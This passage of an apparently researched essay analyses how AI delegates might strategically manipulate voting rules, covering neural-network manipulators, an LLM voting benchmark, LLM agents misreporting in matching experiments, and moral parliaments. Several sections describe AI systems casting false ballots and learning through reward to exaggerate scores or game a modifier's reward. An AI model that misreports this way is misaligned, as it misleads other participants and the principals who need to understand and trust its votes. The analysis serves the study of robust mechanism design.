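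Instant runoff resisted manipulation by the networks quite well, although the ideal manipulator profited more from it than from some other rules. Its one weak point was that networks given only the winner under sincere voting reached 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's profit. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, the least manipulable of the eight rules overall, the same information gave a profit that was negative or barely positive. The third way of generating preferences placed voters and options on a plane, with voters preferring nearby options. With these preferences, even the best networks could not profit from manipulating Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle.

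A small example shows why such rules are hard to exploit. Suppose five delegates vote by Minimax, and a lottery settles ties:

| Delegate | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 3 | C, A, B |
| 4 | B, C, A |
| 5 | B, A, C |

A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. If delegate 5 reports B, C, A instead, C beats A by three votes to two, creating a majority cycle. A and B now tie because each one's worst defeat is by one vote, while C loses to B by three votes. Delegate 5, whose favourite is B, has turned a certain win for A into an even chance of A or B. Split Cycle gives the same tie. But the false report works only because A's victories over B and C were both as narrow as possible, and delegate 5 would need to know that.

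The results for Nanson's rule are further evidence that computational hardness offers little protection. Manipulating the rule is NP-hard if the number of options can grow without limit, yet the networks learned to manipulate it profitably under two of the three ways of generating preferences. More options did make their task harder, because as the number rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator's profit grew but the networks captured a smaller share of it.

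These were small, simple networks, and more capable delegates could presumably come closer to the ideal manipulator. That matters most for instant runoff, where the networks fell furthest short of the ideal. Instant runoff's resistance to manipulation depends on delegates knowing little or reasoning poorly. Minimax and Split Cycle are safer against more capable delegates, because even the ideal manipulator gains less under them.

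### A benchmark for language models

A language model that votes on someone's behalf would usually read a description of the election, not a table of numbers. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, with 600 elections that each have five voters and three to five options. The model reads its own ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and then casts a ballot. A program tries every ballot the model could have cast and finds exactly which ones would have helped.

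In half of the elections, the model can gain by casting a false ballot. The other half, where no false ballot helps, are included to catch models that misreport for no benefit. Each election comes with four prompts: a request to vote in line with the model's true preferences, a request to secure the best achievable winner, a statement stressing that honest voting matters, and a statement that the model is an expert in computational social choice. With four models, this would produce 9,600 ballots.

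The paper contains no model results, only baselines. A ballot chosen at random from all valid ones improves the outcome in 22% of the elections where improvement is possible. The rate varies by rule:

| Rule | Random ballot succeeds | Best possible gain, in places on the voter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 29.9% | 1.32 |
| Plurality | 26.9% | 1.32 |
| Copeland | 21.7% | 1.25 |
| Approval | 18.7% | 1.10 |
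| Borda | 12.8% | 1.32 |

(Copeland's rule gives an option one point for each head-to-head victory and half a point for each tie.)

A model that succeeds 22% of the time has therefore shown no strategic ability. Random ballots can also make the result worse for the delegate, so across the elections it could manipulate, they improve the result by an average of only 0.05 places, compared with 1.26 for the best ballots.

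Borda comes last in this table, although Holliday and colleagues found it one of the easiest rules to exploit. The benchmark's figures cover only elections where manipulation is possible, while the networks' average profit also depends on how often such elections occur and whether partial information is enough to identify them. Borda's profitable ballots probably also follow a pattern that is easy to learn, such as moving the strongest rival to the bottom. If so, a language model may do much better than chance under Borda.

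### What language models have done so far

No published experiment seems to have measured how often language models find false ballots that benefit them under the standard voting rules. The closest evidence comes from matching, where participants rank possible partners, such as schools, and a procedure pairs them up. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) includes tests of the Boston mechanism, under which schools first admit the pupils who rank them first. A pupil who ranks a popular school first and is rejected may find their second choice already full, so ranking a safer school first can get them a better place. In the paper's tests, language-model agents that knew the others' preferences and the number of places misreported their own preferences and often got better matches by doing so. Under a more complex procedure, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, their false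 rankings often left them worse off, even in markets where a well-chosen false ranking would have helped.

Models also make mistakes when manipulation cannot help them. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) covers deferred acceptance, a matching procedure that is strategyproof for the applying side. When the procedure put questions to the agents one after another, Claude made errors in 16 of 194 decisions. Under another interface, four models together made five errors in 1,344 decisions. If the way a question is asked can change the error rate this much, a designer may get more sincere ballots by asking for them differently.

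Biases can also look like strategy to an observer who sees only the ballots. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) found that the votes of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 changed with the voting method and the order of the options. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families compared pairs of answers. Each family favoured answers from its own models by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and 55% of the verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places.

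In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), language models proposed laws and voted on them, earning 10 points for a winning proposal or 5 points each if the vote was undecided. In groups of ten different models, agents voted for their own proposals between 3% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. Among copies of one model, the rate reached 87%. If all ten agents had always voted for themselves, each would have earned 5 points a round, whereas a clear win gives 10 points to one agent and nothing to the other nine. Voting mostly for others was therefore a poor way to earn points. Because the agents had no assigned preferences over the laws, it's impossible to say which of their votes were insincere.

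Lack of theoretical knowledge is probably not the main obstacle. For *Social Choice Quiz Results*, Peters (2026) tested eleven model configurations on 25 questions about social choice theory in February 2026. The best, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 20 correctly, and the others answered between 5 and 17. The test was informal, with all the questions in a single prompt, and stronger models have appeared since.

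Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, studied a simpler vote. Three groups each had a representative, and a language model took all three parts, with instructions to win as many points as possible for whichever group it was speaking for. One of the three had the harder task of choosing a plan, and then they all voted yes or no. If the plan failed, every group received a fallback payoff. With only two outcomes left, a representative has no reason to vote insincerely, and the models voted as expected. In the final experiment, which used Qwen3-Next-80B and required unanimity, all 37 plans that benefited everyone passed. Each of the other 83 would have made one group lose points, and in each case that group's representative vetoed the plan.

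The representative that proposed the plan did much worse. It had all the information it needed to predict the votes but mostly failed to use it. In one game, the fallback was worth 41 points to its own group and 42 to each of the others. It could have offered a plan worth 57, 47 and 50, which was better for every group, but it offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, which the second representative predictably vetoed. Such failures were so common that, without help, only 6 of 60 games ended in a plan that benefited everyone, although picking a plan at random would have put one to the vote half the time. When the proposer saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31.

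### When delegates can predict one another's ballots

A delegate that predicts the other ballots better comes closer to the ideal manipulator, and under instant runoff most of the gain from manipulation comes from getting close to that ideal. The delegate doesn't need special training to do this. It can generate many plausible sets of ballots for the other delegates, try each of its own possible ballots against all of them, and submit the one with the best average result. Language models may be good at generating plausible ballots if the other principals have made their views public.

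The delegate may not need to predict every ballot either. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) measures how truthful a rule is by how many other ballots a cautious voter must know before it has a safe manipulation, meaning one that might help and cannot hurt. In the five-delegate Borda example, the delegate ranks A, B, C and considers reporting A, C, B. If it knows only that two of the others will report A, B, C, the false ballot is safe. Those two ballots and its own give A 6 points, and C cannot get more than 5 whatever the remaining two delegates report. The switch can therefore change the result only by making A win instead of B.

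If the delegate knows of only one such ally, a false ballot is risky because the other three might report C-B-A, C-A-B and B-C-A. With a sincere ballot, all three options would then have 5 points and A would win the tie. With the false ballot, C would win with 6 points, which is the delegate's worst result.

Once several delegates predict and respond to each other, they should no longer expect sincere ballots. Suppose three delegates vote by plurality, again with alphabetical tie-breaking. Delegate 1 supports A, delegate 2 ranks B, C, A, and delegate 3 ranks C, B, A. If all vote sincerely, A wins the tie, although delegates 2 and 3 both rank it last. Delegate 2 could prevent this by voting for C, or delegate 3 could by voting for B. If both switch at once, the vote is a three-way tie again and A still wins. Each then has a reason to switch back, and if they keep switching simultaneously,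 A wins every round. *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) is about this kind of process, in which plurality voters all revise their votes at the same time. If the two delegates took turns, A would lose as soon as one of them switched.

Prediction alone doesn't help them, because each needs to know whether the other will give way. They would do better if they could talk or had a shared convention for choosing between B and C. Copies of one model might have such a convention without discussing it, or they might fail because they all give way or all hold out.

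Human voters often miss chances to get a better result. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) analyzes elections in which groups of four people chose a leader for a task. In 70% of them, at least one person could have done better by acting differently, judging by the preferences people had reported. If AI delegates found these chances, the same rule could produce quite different results, so a good record with human voters is weak evidence that a rule will work well for delegates.

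Designers can also use learning to resist manipulation. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) describes training a neural network to serve as the voting rule while simulated voters try to manipulate it. Some of these voters know only their own preferences, some know everyone's, and some know who would win if everyone voted honestly. But a learned rule may have faults. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, trained networks to imitate standard voting rules. The networks usually picked the right winners, but they markedly violated anonymity, the requirement that the result not depend on who cast which ballot. Training on extra examples of the principle did not fix this. Losing delegates would have good reason to object to such a rule, and nobody could check the result by recounting the votes by hand.

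### Whether manipulation does harm

All of this matters less if manipulation is harmless. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees, 2008) argues that democrats should not worry about the complaints that manipulation is insincere and that it makes decisions less transparent. The complaint about insincerity does seem weak for AI delegates, because if everyone knows that they may vote strategically, nobody will assume that their ballots are sincere. Transparency is a more serious concern, because principals need to understand how their delegates voted.

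Manipulation can also correct a rule's mistakes. In the earlier example with 21 voters, instant runoff elects B, although C is the Condorcet winner. Five of the voters rank A, C, B, D. If one of them reports C, A, B, D instead, A, B and C have seven first places each after D drops out. With a lottery to decide which of them drops out next, C wins if A or B drops out, and B wins if C does. The false ballot therefore gives C a two-in-three chance of winning. The voter who cast it is one of the eleven who prefer C to B.

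*Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) simulated artificial voters that learned by trial and error how to vote on public projects in Aarau and Toulouse. They learned to give more support to cheaper projects, which left them more satisfied with the results than the real voters had been and spread the benefits more evenly. But these agents all learned to compromise together, which is different from one capable delegate exploiting a group of sincere ones.

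In the Minimax example above, Delegate 5 alone turned a certain win for the Condorcet winner into a lottery that three of the five delegates would have rejected. A lone manipulator can sometimes do much more damage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses methods for training an AI system on the judgements of several people. Under one of them, a single person who misreports can make the resulting system almost arbitrarily bad for the group. This worst-case result doesn't show how often such damage would occur. In the matching experiments, where agents did misreport, some got a worse match than they would have if everyone had been honest, but more got a better one.

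Minorities can also be harmed when delegates vote sincerely. Ali had GPT-4.1 play 12 games with conflicting interests, playing each game twice under each voting rule. Majority rule passed 15 plans in 24 votes, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Unanimity passed only two, and both benefited everyone. With the same offers and ballots, requiring three yes votes would have blocked all 15 plans that majority rule passed. Raising the threshold may therefore protect minorities more than making delegates honest.

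The better argument against manipulation is the earlier one, that it favours principals with stronger models. Making a rule harder to manipulate can even increase their advantage. Stable Voting takes larger networks to manipulate than Borda does, so fewer principals succeed, but only those who can afford the larger networks benefit. Whether this outweighs the cases in which manipulation improves the result is an open empirical question, and Holliday and colleagues leave to future work whether learned manipulations harm or benefit society. The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues would supply some of the data, because it records how each ballot a model casts changes the result for all five voters, not just the one the model represents.

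## Adding up scores: the Automated Moral Parliament

Most of the voting rules in those experiments take a name or a ranking from each delegate, but delegates in the Automated Moral Parliament give numbers. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) proposed it in *Automated Parliaments* to help a language model answer morally contentious questions. Its three delegates represent different moral theories. The deontologist judges acts by whether they follow moral rules, the utilitarian by how much well-being they produce, and the virtue ethicist by what a person of good character would do.

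Each delegate consists of three models. A generator writes an answer, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores any answer from 0 (contrary to the theory) to 1 (fully in line with it). A decision takes four steps:

1. Each generator answers the question.
2. The answers go round in a circle until both of the other delegates have modified each one.
3. Every evaluator scores all three finished answers.
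4. A simple program multiplies each score by the designer's credence in the theory, meaning how likely the designer thinks it is to be right. The answer with the highest total wins.

In the paper's example, twenty people are stranded on an island with little food. The utilitarian generator proposes feeding people according to what they can contribute to the group. The virtue ethicist's modifier adds that they should donate any extra food, and the deontologist's modifier makes this a moral obligation.

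The evaluators are trained first, on example answers that people have scored. The generators and modifiers are then trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. A modifier's reward rises with its own evaluator's score for the new version and with the total score. It also gets a bonus if its version has the highest total, but only if its own evaluator scores that version above a threshold. Without the threshold, a modifier could get the bonus for a version that scores well with the other theories' evaluators but poorly with its own. The delegates are supposed to believe that the winner is chosen by proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but the program picks the option with the highest total.

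### What the test measured

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave the 2023 versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 questions with answers, each with a human-assigned score for every theory, and then had the models score 20 more. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the models' 60 scores and the human ones:

| Model | Baseline error | Error with 40 examples | Reduction |
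|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 35.2% |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 | 64.3% |

The paper's headline figure, a 57.3% lower loss, is the average of the three reductions.

The baseline models had no examples. According to the text, they also gave a single score for all three theories, although the appendix lists three scores for each answer. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from separating the theories. Bard's baseline may have scored the wrong thing. One answer rejects taking organs from prisoners without their consent. The human score for deontology was 0.9, but Bard gave 0.1, perhaps because it was scoring the organ harvesting instead of the refusal. A few examples would correct this mistake without teaching the model anything about deontology.

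A program that ignored the questions and always gave each theory's average score from the 40 examples would have had an error of about 3.9, which is lower than all three baselines and nearly as low as that of ChatGPT with examples.

Even with the examples, the models' scores were typically off by 0.22 to 0.25. The human scores are not entirely consistent either. Two of the 40 examples have the same answer and almost the same question, whether one may break a promise when something more important comes up, but their scores for virtue ethics are 0.8 and 0.6.

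The test measured agreement with human-assigned scores. Because the scores didn't determine which answer won, the results don't show how evaluators would behave if they could gain from misreporting.

### Why exaggeration pays

The parliament's last step is score voting, in which each voter gives every option a number within a fixed range and the highest total wins. As noted earlier, adding up scores gets around Arrow's theorem but not Gibbard's. Suppose the three theories have equal weight and the delegates' sincere scores are these:

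| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Delegate 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Delegate 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

B wins. But if delegate 1 reports 0 for B, B's total drops to 1.1 and A, delegate 1's favourite, wins. Delegate 1 does not have to lie about its ranking to do this, because any score for B between 0 and 0.7 is enough.

Extreme exaggeration is risky if delegate 1 is unsure of the other scores. Suppose delegate 3 might instead report 0.3 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C:

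| Delegate 1's score for B | Winner if delegate 3 reports 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | Winner if delegate 3 reports 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (sincere) | B | B |
| 0 | A | C |
| 0.6 | A | B |

If the delegate reports 0, C, its worst option, could win, while reporting 0.6 gets it the best available result either way. This fits what *Overstating* (Nuñez and Laslier, 2010) found, that strategic voters in large elections with several candidates exaggerate how strongly they feel, but need not when there are few voters.

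Because the parliament has only three members, the most effective false scores may differ only modestly from the true ones. Such false scores would be hard to catch, because the difference between 0.8 and 0.6 is smaller than the evaluators' typical error in the test, and no text of moral philosophy establishes which score is correct.

### How training could teach a scorer to exaggerate

An evaluator could learn to vote strategically without being instructed to, and even without a concept of an election. Suppose a developer rewarded delegate 1's evaluator according to how good the winning answer is by the standards of delegate 1's theory. The evaluator's scores vary a little from one attempt to the next. Whenever its score for B falls below 0.7, A wins and the reward rises from 0.8 to 1.0. Training makes whatever preceded a high reward more likely, so the evaluator learns to exaggerate by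 giving B low scores more often.

Something similar happened in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020), which trained moral theories as voters. The theories voted on what a simulated agent should do in simple versions of the trolley problem, the dilemma of whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Each theory had a budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and learned to spend it tactically, in whatever way served the theory best. A theory that only slightly preferred one action to another might put its whole budget on the first, so an action that was no theory's first choice could not win, even if it was a good compromise. Training also often failed to reach a stable equilibrium.

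Their remedy was to replace the votes that delegates chose with predicted scores. For each theory, a model predicts how much good each action would do by that theory's standards. A formula then rescales the predictions so that no theory gains influence by using bigger numbers, and weights them by credence in each theory. An exaggerated score is therefore a prediction error, which training corrects.

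Fixed labels protect the Automated Moral Parliament in much the same way. An evaluator that learns only to match human scores gains nothing when the answer its theory favours wins, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The protection comes entirely from this training, since the voting rule still rewards false scores. It would disappear if a developer later trained the whole delegate on results.

The people who write the labels can also bias them. Someone who wants utilitarianism to prevail could label its second-best answers 0, and the evaluator would learn the exaggeration as if it were the theory's sincere view. Even honest labels can shift influence by accident. In the 20 test items, the human scores for utilitarianism range from 0 to 1, but those for virtue ethics range only from 0.6 to 1. If competing answers to a single question showed the same pattern, utilitarianism would affect the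 totals more than virtue ethics at equal credence. Nobody knows in advance how the evaluator will score answers to a question unlike any of the examples.

The modifiers have more room for strategy, because they are rewarded for high scores and for winning. Ouwerx and colleagues worry that a deontological modifier might recommend sacrificing one person to save five just to please the other two evaluators. A modifier that could only add text might leave an answer in place and append a sentence calling it immoral. Both are strategic moves in the wider procedure, even though neither involves a false ballot, so honest evaluators alone do not make the parliament strategyproof.

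### Averaging numbers

Some decisions call for a number, such as the percentage of a budget that should go to a project. Suppose five delegates want 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, and the outcome is the average of their reports. If all report sincerely, the outcome is 42. The delegate that wants 60 can raise it to 50 by reporting 100 instead. That is its best choice, because it would have to report 150 to get 60, and reports can't exceed 100.

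The others can do the same. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, work out what happens when everyone votes strategically and knows what the others want. A delegate's best reply is the report that brings the average to its preferred number or, if no report can do that, the end of the scale that brings the average closest. The equilibrium outcome is unique. With five equal voters, it is the median of their five preferred numbers and the numbers 20, 40, 60 and 80. Here that is 40. The three delegates that want less than 40 report 0, and the two that want more report 100.

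When everyone manipulates, the result moves by only 2 points, compared with 8 for a lone manipulator. Renault and Trannoy show that in large groups the shift is at most about 21 points on such a scale. The greater danger in this example is that only some delegates vote strategically, which again favours principals with better models. When all delegates manipulate, their ballots also become less useful to the principals who supervise them, because every score is then 0 or 100.

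Evidence on how people behave under averaging is mixed. Renault and Trannoy point to a French training tax that firms may divide among several educational institutions. Most firms, especially small ones, give it all to one institution, as the theory predicts. But Renault and Trannoy also cite a laboratory experiment by Carla Marchese and Marcello Montefiori in which participants did not misreport strongly, and the results fell between the sincere and strategic predictions.

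### A strategic majority

Averaging can disadvantage a minority much more when delegates report priorities rather than a single number. In the Moral Machine, an online study, millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed inferring from each person's choices the weight they give each feature of an accident, then averaging those weights across the population. A car would add up the weighted features of each possible outcome and choose the outcome with the highest score.

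Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse this proposal in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* Their model has a majority group and a minority group, and the members of each group share the same priorities. Each group reports a vector, a list of weights that can be pictured as an arrow. All arrows have the same length, so a group cannot gain influence by reporting larger numbers. The average weights each arrow by the size of its group, and only the direction of the result matters. The model assumes that cases are spread evenly in all directions, so two arrows give different verdicts on a share of cases equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. Each group therefore wants the average to point as close as possible to its own true direction.

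Suppose 70% of the population cares only about how many people survive, and the other 30% cares only about sparing those who obeyed the traffic laws. With the weight on survivors listed first, the two groups' true vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90° apart. If both groups report sincerely, the average is (0.7, 0.3), which is 23° from the majority's vector. The minority therefore gets its way in 23/90, or 26%, of the cases on which the groups disagree, which is less than its 30% share of the population. If the true vectors were 150° apart, they would largely cancel out, and the minority would get its way in only 13% of those cases.

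If the majority now reports (0.90, −0.43), it claims to oppose sparing the law-abiding when it is actually indifferent. The average becomes about (0.63, 0), which points exactly in the majority's true direction, so the minority loses every disputed case. The minority's sincere vector is already its best reply, so misreporting would not help it.

Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can cancel out the minority's report in this way, whatever that report is, so the minority loses every dispute in any equilibrium in which the groups do not randomise. Such an equilibrium exists exactly when the angle between the true vectors is less than 180° − arcsin(*α*/(1 − *α*)), where *α* is the minority's share of the population. The limit is about 155° for a 30% minority and about 125° for a 45% minority.

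The limit exists because the majority has to tilt its report away from the minority's, by about 25° for a 30% minority. If the groups' true vectors are more than 155° apart, this tilt takes the majority's report past the point directly opposite the minority's true vector. The minority then does better by pulling the average round from the other side, so the majority has to tilt the other way, and neither group ever settles on a report. This could save the minority from losing completely, but the outcome would depend on which group guessed the other's report correctly.

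The scale from 0 to 100 gives a minority some protection that arrows do not. If 70% of the voters want 10 and 30% want 90, the majority cannot report less than 0, so the minority can hold the average at 30 by reporting 100. With arrows, the majority can always compensate by turning its arrows further.

The model is deliberately simple and treats each group as uniform. Real groups are not, though Feffer and colleagues argue that more varied preferences would not remove the problem. They also argue, less formally, that members of a group need not coordinate, as long as each knows the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. AI delegates might estimate both from past decisions. It would not help much to ask delegates to choose between pairs of accidents, as the Moral Machine did, instead of asking for their weights, because a delegate could answer each question as someone with the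 false weights would.

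## A moral parliament decided by lottery

When a voting rule averages reports, a strategic majority can completely cancel out a minority. Drawing one ballot at random prevents this, because the majority cannot change the chance of drawing a minority ballot by changing what it writes on its own ballots. The moral parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 and developed with the philosopher Toby Ord, uses such a lottery to help a person act when unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gave the first formal account of the moral parliament.

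Each theory gets seats in proportion to the person's credence in it, so a theory she considers 40% likely gets 40 of 100 seats. The delegates first negotiate, and may propose new options, promise to vote for a compromise, or trade votes on one decision for votes on another. Then each delegate votes for a single option. Under proportional chances voting, an option with 30 of the 100 votes has a 30% chance of winning.

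Newberry and Ord want to avoid the faults of simpler methods. One such method is to follow the most likely theory. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten variants, and 10% in egoism. Egoism is then her most likely single theory, because each utilitarian variant gets only 9%, yet she is 90% sure that egoism is wrong. In the parliament, the 90 utilitarian delegates can vote together when they agree about a decision, whichever variants they represent. A more popular method is to add up each option's value under every theory, weighted by credence. But a theory that assigns enormous stakes everywhere can dominate the sum, such as one on which accidentally killing an insect is as bad as killing a human being. In the parliament, a theory's influence depends on its number of seats, regardless of the stakes it assigns.

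The lottery gives the delegates of large theories a reason to bargain with those of small ones. Suppose a majority holds 90 seats and values A at 1, B at 0 and a compromise C at 0.95, while a minority with 10 seats values B at 1, A at 0 and C at 0.5. Under plurality, the majority votes for A and wins. Under the lottery, if each side votes for its favourite, the majority can expect 0.9 and the minority 0.1, so both would do better if everyone voted for C.

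### What Gibbard proved about lotteries

Without the bargaining, proportional chances voting is random dictatorship, which draws one ballot and enacts its top choice. Newberry and Ord acknowledge the similarity but dislike the name, because the ballot drawn may be a vote for a compromise.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, identified which lotteries are strategyproof. Voters submit strict rankings, and the rule gives each option a probability of winning. The rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise its expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever utilities underlie its true ranking. Every such rule is a random mixture of components, each of which either responds to only one voter's ballot or lets only two options win. Within each component, if a voter swaps two neighbouring options in its ranking, probability may move only between those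 two, and never away from the one that rises.

Gibbard credits Hugo Sonnenschein with a corollary about strategyproof rules for choosing among at least three options. If such a rule never picks an option when every voter ranks the same other option above it, the rule must be a random mixture of dictatorships. The mixture cannot include a component that chooses only between A and B, because that component would pick one of them even when every voter ranked C above both. Each component therefore depends on a single voter's ballot. Suppose that voter ranks A above B. B could not win if all the others did too, and the component ignores their ballots, so B cannot win under it however they vote. The component therefore always picks that voter's favourite. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, each voter's ballot has the same chance of deciding, and the rule is random dictatorship.

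A sincere vote is dominant here. In a parliament of 100, a delegate that switches its vote from A to C moves one percentage point of probability from A to C, whatever the other 99 do. If it prefers A, the switch can only hurt it.

### Why compromises come apart

The same fact makes it hard to keep a compromise. Suppose two blocs hold 50 seats each. Bloc 1 values A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0. Bloc 2 values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. The table gives the expected value for bloc 1, then for bloc 2:

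| | Bloc 2 votes C | Bloc 2 votes B |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 votes C | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.45, 0.95 |
| Bloc 1 votes A | 0.95, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both blocs would like to agree on C. But each does better by breaking the agreement, bloc 1 by voting for A and bloc 2 by voting for B, whether or not the other keeps it. If both break it, each gets 0.5 instead of 0.9. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Single delegates have the same incentive. If one member of bloc 1 switches back to A, its theory gains 0.001 and the other theory loses 0.009.

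Newberry and Ord argue that the lottery creates "a strong incentive for delegates to find good compromise options". It gives delegates an incentive to agree to a compromise, but not to keep that agreement when they vote.

A better-designed lottery would not solve this. Another of Gibbard's corollaries shows that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule must be dictatorial if it never produces a lottery when every voter would prefer some other lottery. His proof uses the same pattern of preferences, in which one voter opposes all the others and each side values a compromise more than its chance of getting its own way.

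The dilemma can also arise without a lottery. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor, Jane, who is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If each theory controls half her savings, one half goes to a fertility charity and the other to a contraception charity, and the donations cancel out. Both theories would do better if she spent everything on malaria bed nets, which the paper values at 3 for each theory, compared with 0 when the donations cancel out. But if they agree to fund bed nets and only one theory breaks the agreement, that theory gets 6.5 and the other gets −3.5.

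### What could hold a deal together

Newberry and Ord can assume that imaginary delegates keep their promises, but with AI delegates somebody would have to build a way to enforce those promises. A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion that reproduces Bostrom's proposal, suggests letting delegates sell their votes, since a seller cannot change a vote it no longer controls. Software should make this fairly easy. Both blocs could give their ballots to a program that casts them all for C once it has received both sets, and returns them otherwise.

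Repeated votes could also give blocs a reason to keep the deal. If a bloc that breaks it loses the other's cooperation for good, it gains 0.05 now and loses 0.4 in every later round. Keeping the deal is therefore worthwhile if the chance of each further round is at least one in nine. This assumes that everyone can see the ballots. If only the winning option becomes public, cheating goes unnoticed half the time, and the chance of another round has to be at least one in five. AI delegates can keep perfect records of one another's votes, but these help only if the same blocs meet again over similar stakes, which rules out a single momentous decision.

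A drawback of enforcement is that it lets delegates make binding threats as well as binding promises. Bloc 2 could commit to voting for some option that bloc 1 dreads unless bloc 1 votes for B. Without a binding commitment, bloc 1 could ignore the threat, since bloc 2 would do better by voting for B anyway. Bostrom wanted to stipulate that his imaginary parliamentarians do not use blackmail, but he had no full definition of it. Anyone building a real parliament would need such a definition or would have to restrict which commitments the program accepts.

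Binding deals also end the guarantee of sincerity, because the sincere vote is dominant only in the final draw. A delegate negotiating over C can gain by pretending to care less about C than it does, so that the other side has to offer more. Another commenter in the Polymath discussion expects rational delegates to misstate their values this way. A reply proposes decreeing that they "wear their true utility functions on their sleeves", which is easier to do for imaginary delegates than for real ones.

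### Delegates that do not know the rule

In Bostrom's parliament, the delegates bargain and vote as if the lottery decided the outcome, but the option with the most votes actually wins. Newberry and Ord adopt the same device because a real lottery could select an option that nearly everyone rejects. They add that we could get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in a similar way. Plurality still rewards some false ballots, but delegates who believe the lottery will decide the outcome have no reason to cast them.

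This deception is coherent when the delegates are imaginary, because the person using the parliament works out what they would do if they held certain beliefs, and there are no real delegates to discover the truth. Newberry and Ord concede that in a real parliament the deception would become obvious, "at least over time".

AI delegates might soon discover that the lottery is not genuine. If the leading option gets 60% of the votes in every decision, a genuine lottery would pick it six times in a row less than 5% of the time, so a delegate that had seen it win six decisions in a row would have grounds for suspicion. A delegate without such a record may still have come across the trick in its training data, since Bostrom's description has been public since 2009.

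Training could undermine the stipulation even if no delegate works out the actual rule. Like an evaluator in the Automated Moral Parliament trained on results, a delegate rewarded according to the parliament's actual decisions would learn to cast whichever votes do well under plurality, even if its instructions describe a lottery.

Once the delegates know that plurality is the real rule, the minority loses its protection. In the example with 90 and 10 seats, the majority offered the compromise only because it thought it had a 10% chance of losing. If it knows the real rule, it votes for A and wins. The deception can also fail while the delegates still believe in the lottery, if they cannot enforce their deals. They then all vote for their favourites and plurality enacts the option with the most votes, so the minority gets neither the compromise nor its 10% chance.

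### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord try out the parliament on a woman called Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Her parliament has four groups:

| Theory | Seats | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare (only people count) | 40 | Pie, linguine, curry |
| Vertebrate Welfare (pigs count too, but clams hardly do) | 30 | Linguine, curry, pie |
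| Animal Welfare (pigs and clams both count) | 10 | Curry first, order of the others not given |
| No Pork (eating pork is forbidden) | 20 | Linguine and curry equal, pie last |

They expect the parliament to choose curry. Three groups firmly oppose the pie, Animal Welfare objects strongly to the clams, and nobody objects strongly to curry. They add that the example doesn't contain enough detail for a formal verdict.

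Delegates who know that plurality decides have good reason to settle on linguine instead. Linguine beats curry by 70 to 10 in a head-to-head vote, with No Pork's 20 delegates indifferent. It leads the pie by 50 to 40 without Animal Welfare's ten delegates, so it would at worst tie if they all chose the pie. If No Pork votes for curry and everyone else votes for their favourite, the pie wins with 40 votes against 30 for each of the others. No Pork can prevent this by voting for linguine, which it likes as much as curry.

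Animal Welfare and No Pork might instead insist on curry, hoping that Vertebrate Welfare will join them to block the pie. But Human Welfare also prefers linguine to curry, and together with Vertebrate Welfare it has the 70 votes to elect linguine.

Believing in the lottery does not make curry much more likely. Curry is Human Welfare's last choice, so those 40 delegates would prefer any lottery to the certainty of curry. Vertebrate Welfare prefers linguine, and Animal Welfare can offer it nothing on this menu in exchange for its votes. A deal between Human Welfare and No Pork is more plausible. Suppose Human Welfare values the pie at 1, linguine at 0.8 and curry at 0, and No Pork would otherwise vote for curry. Without a deal, Human Welfare can expect 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.64. If both groups switch to linguine, it has 90 votes, and Human Welfare can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. No Pork also gains,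 because nobody votes for the pie any more.

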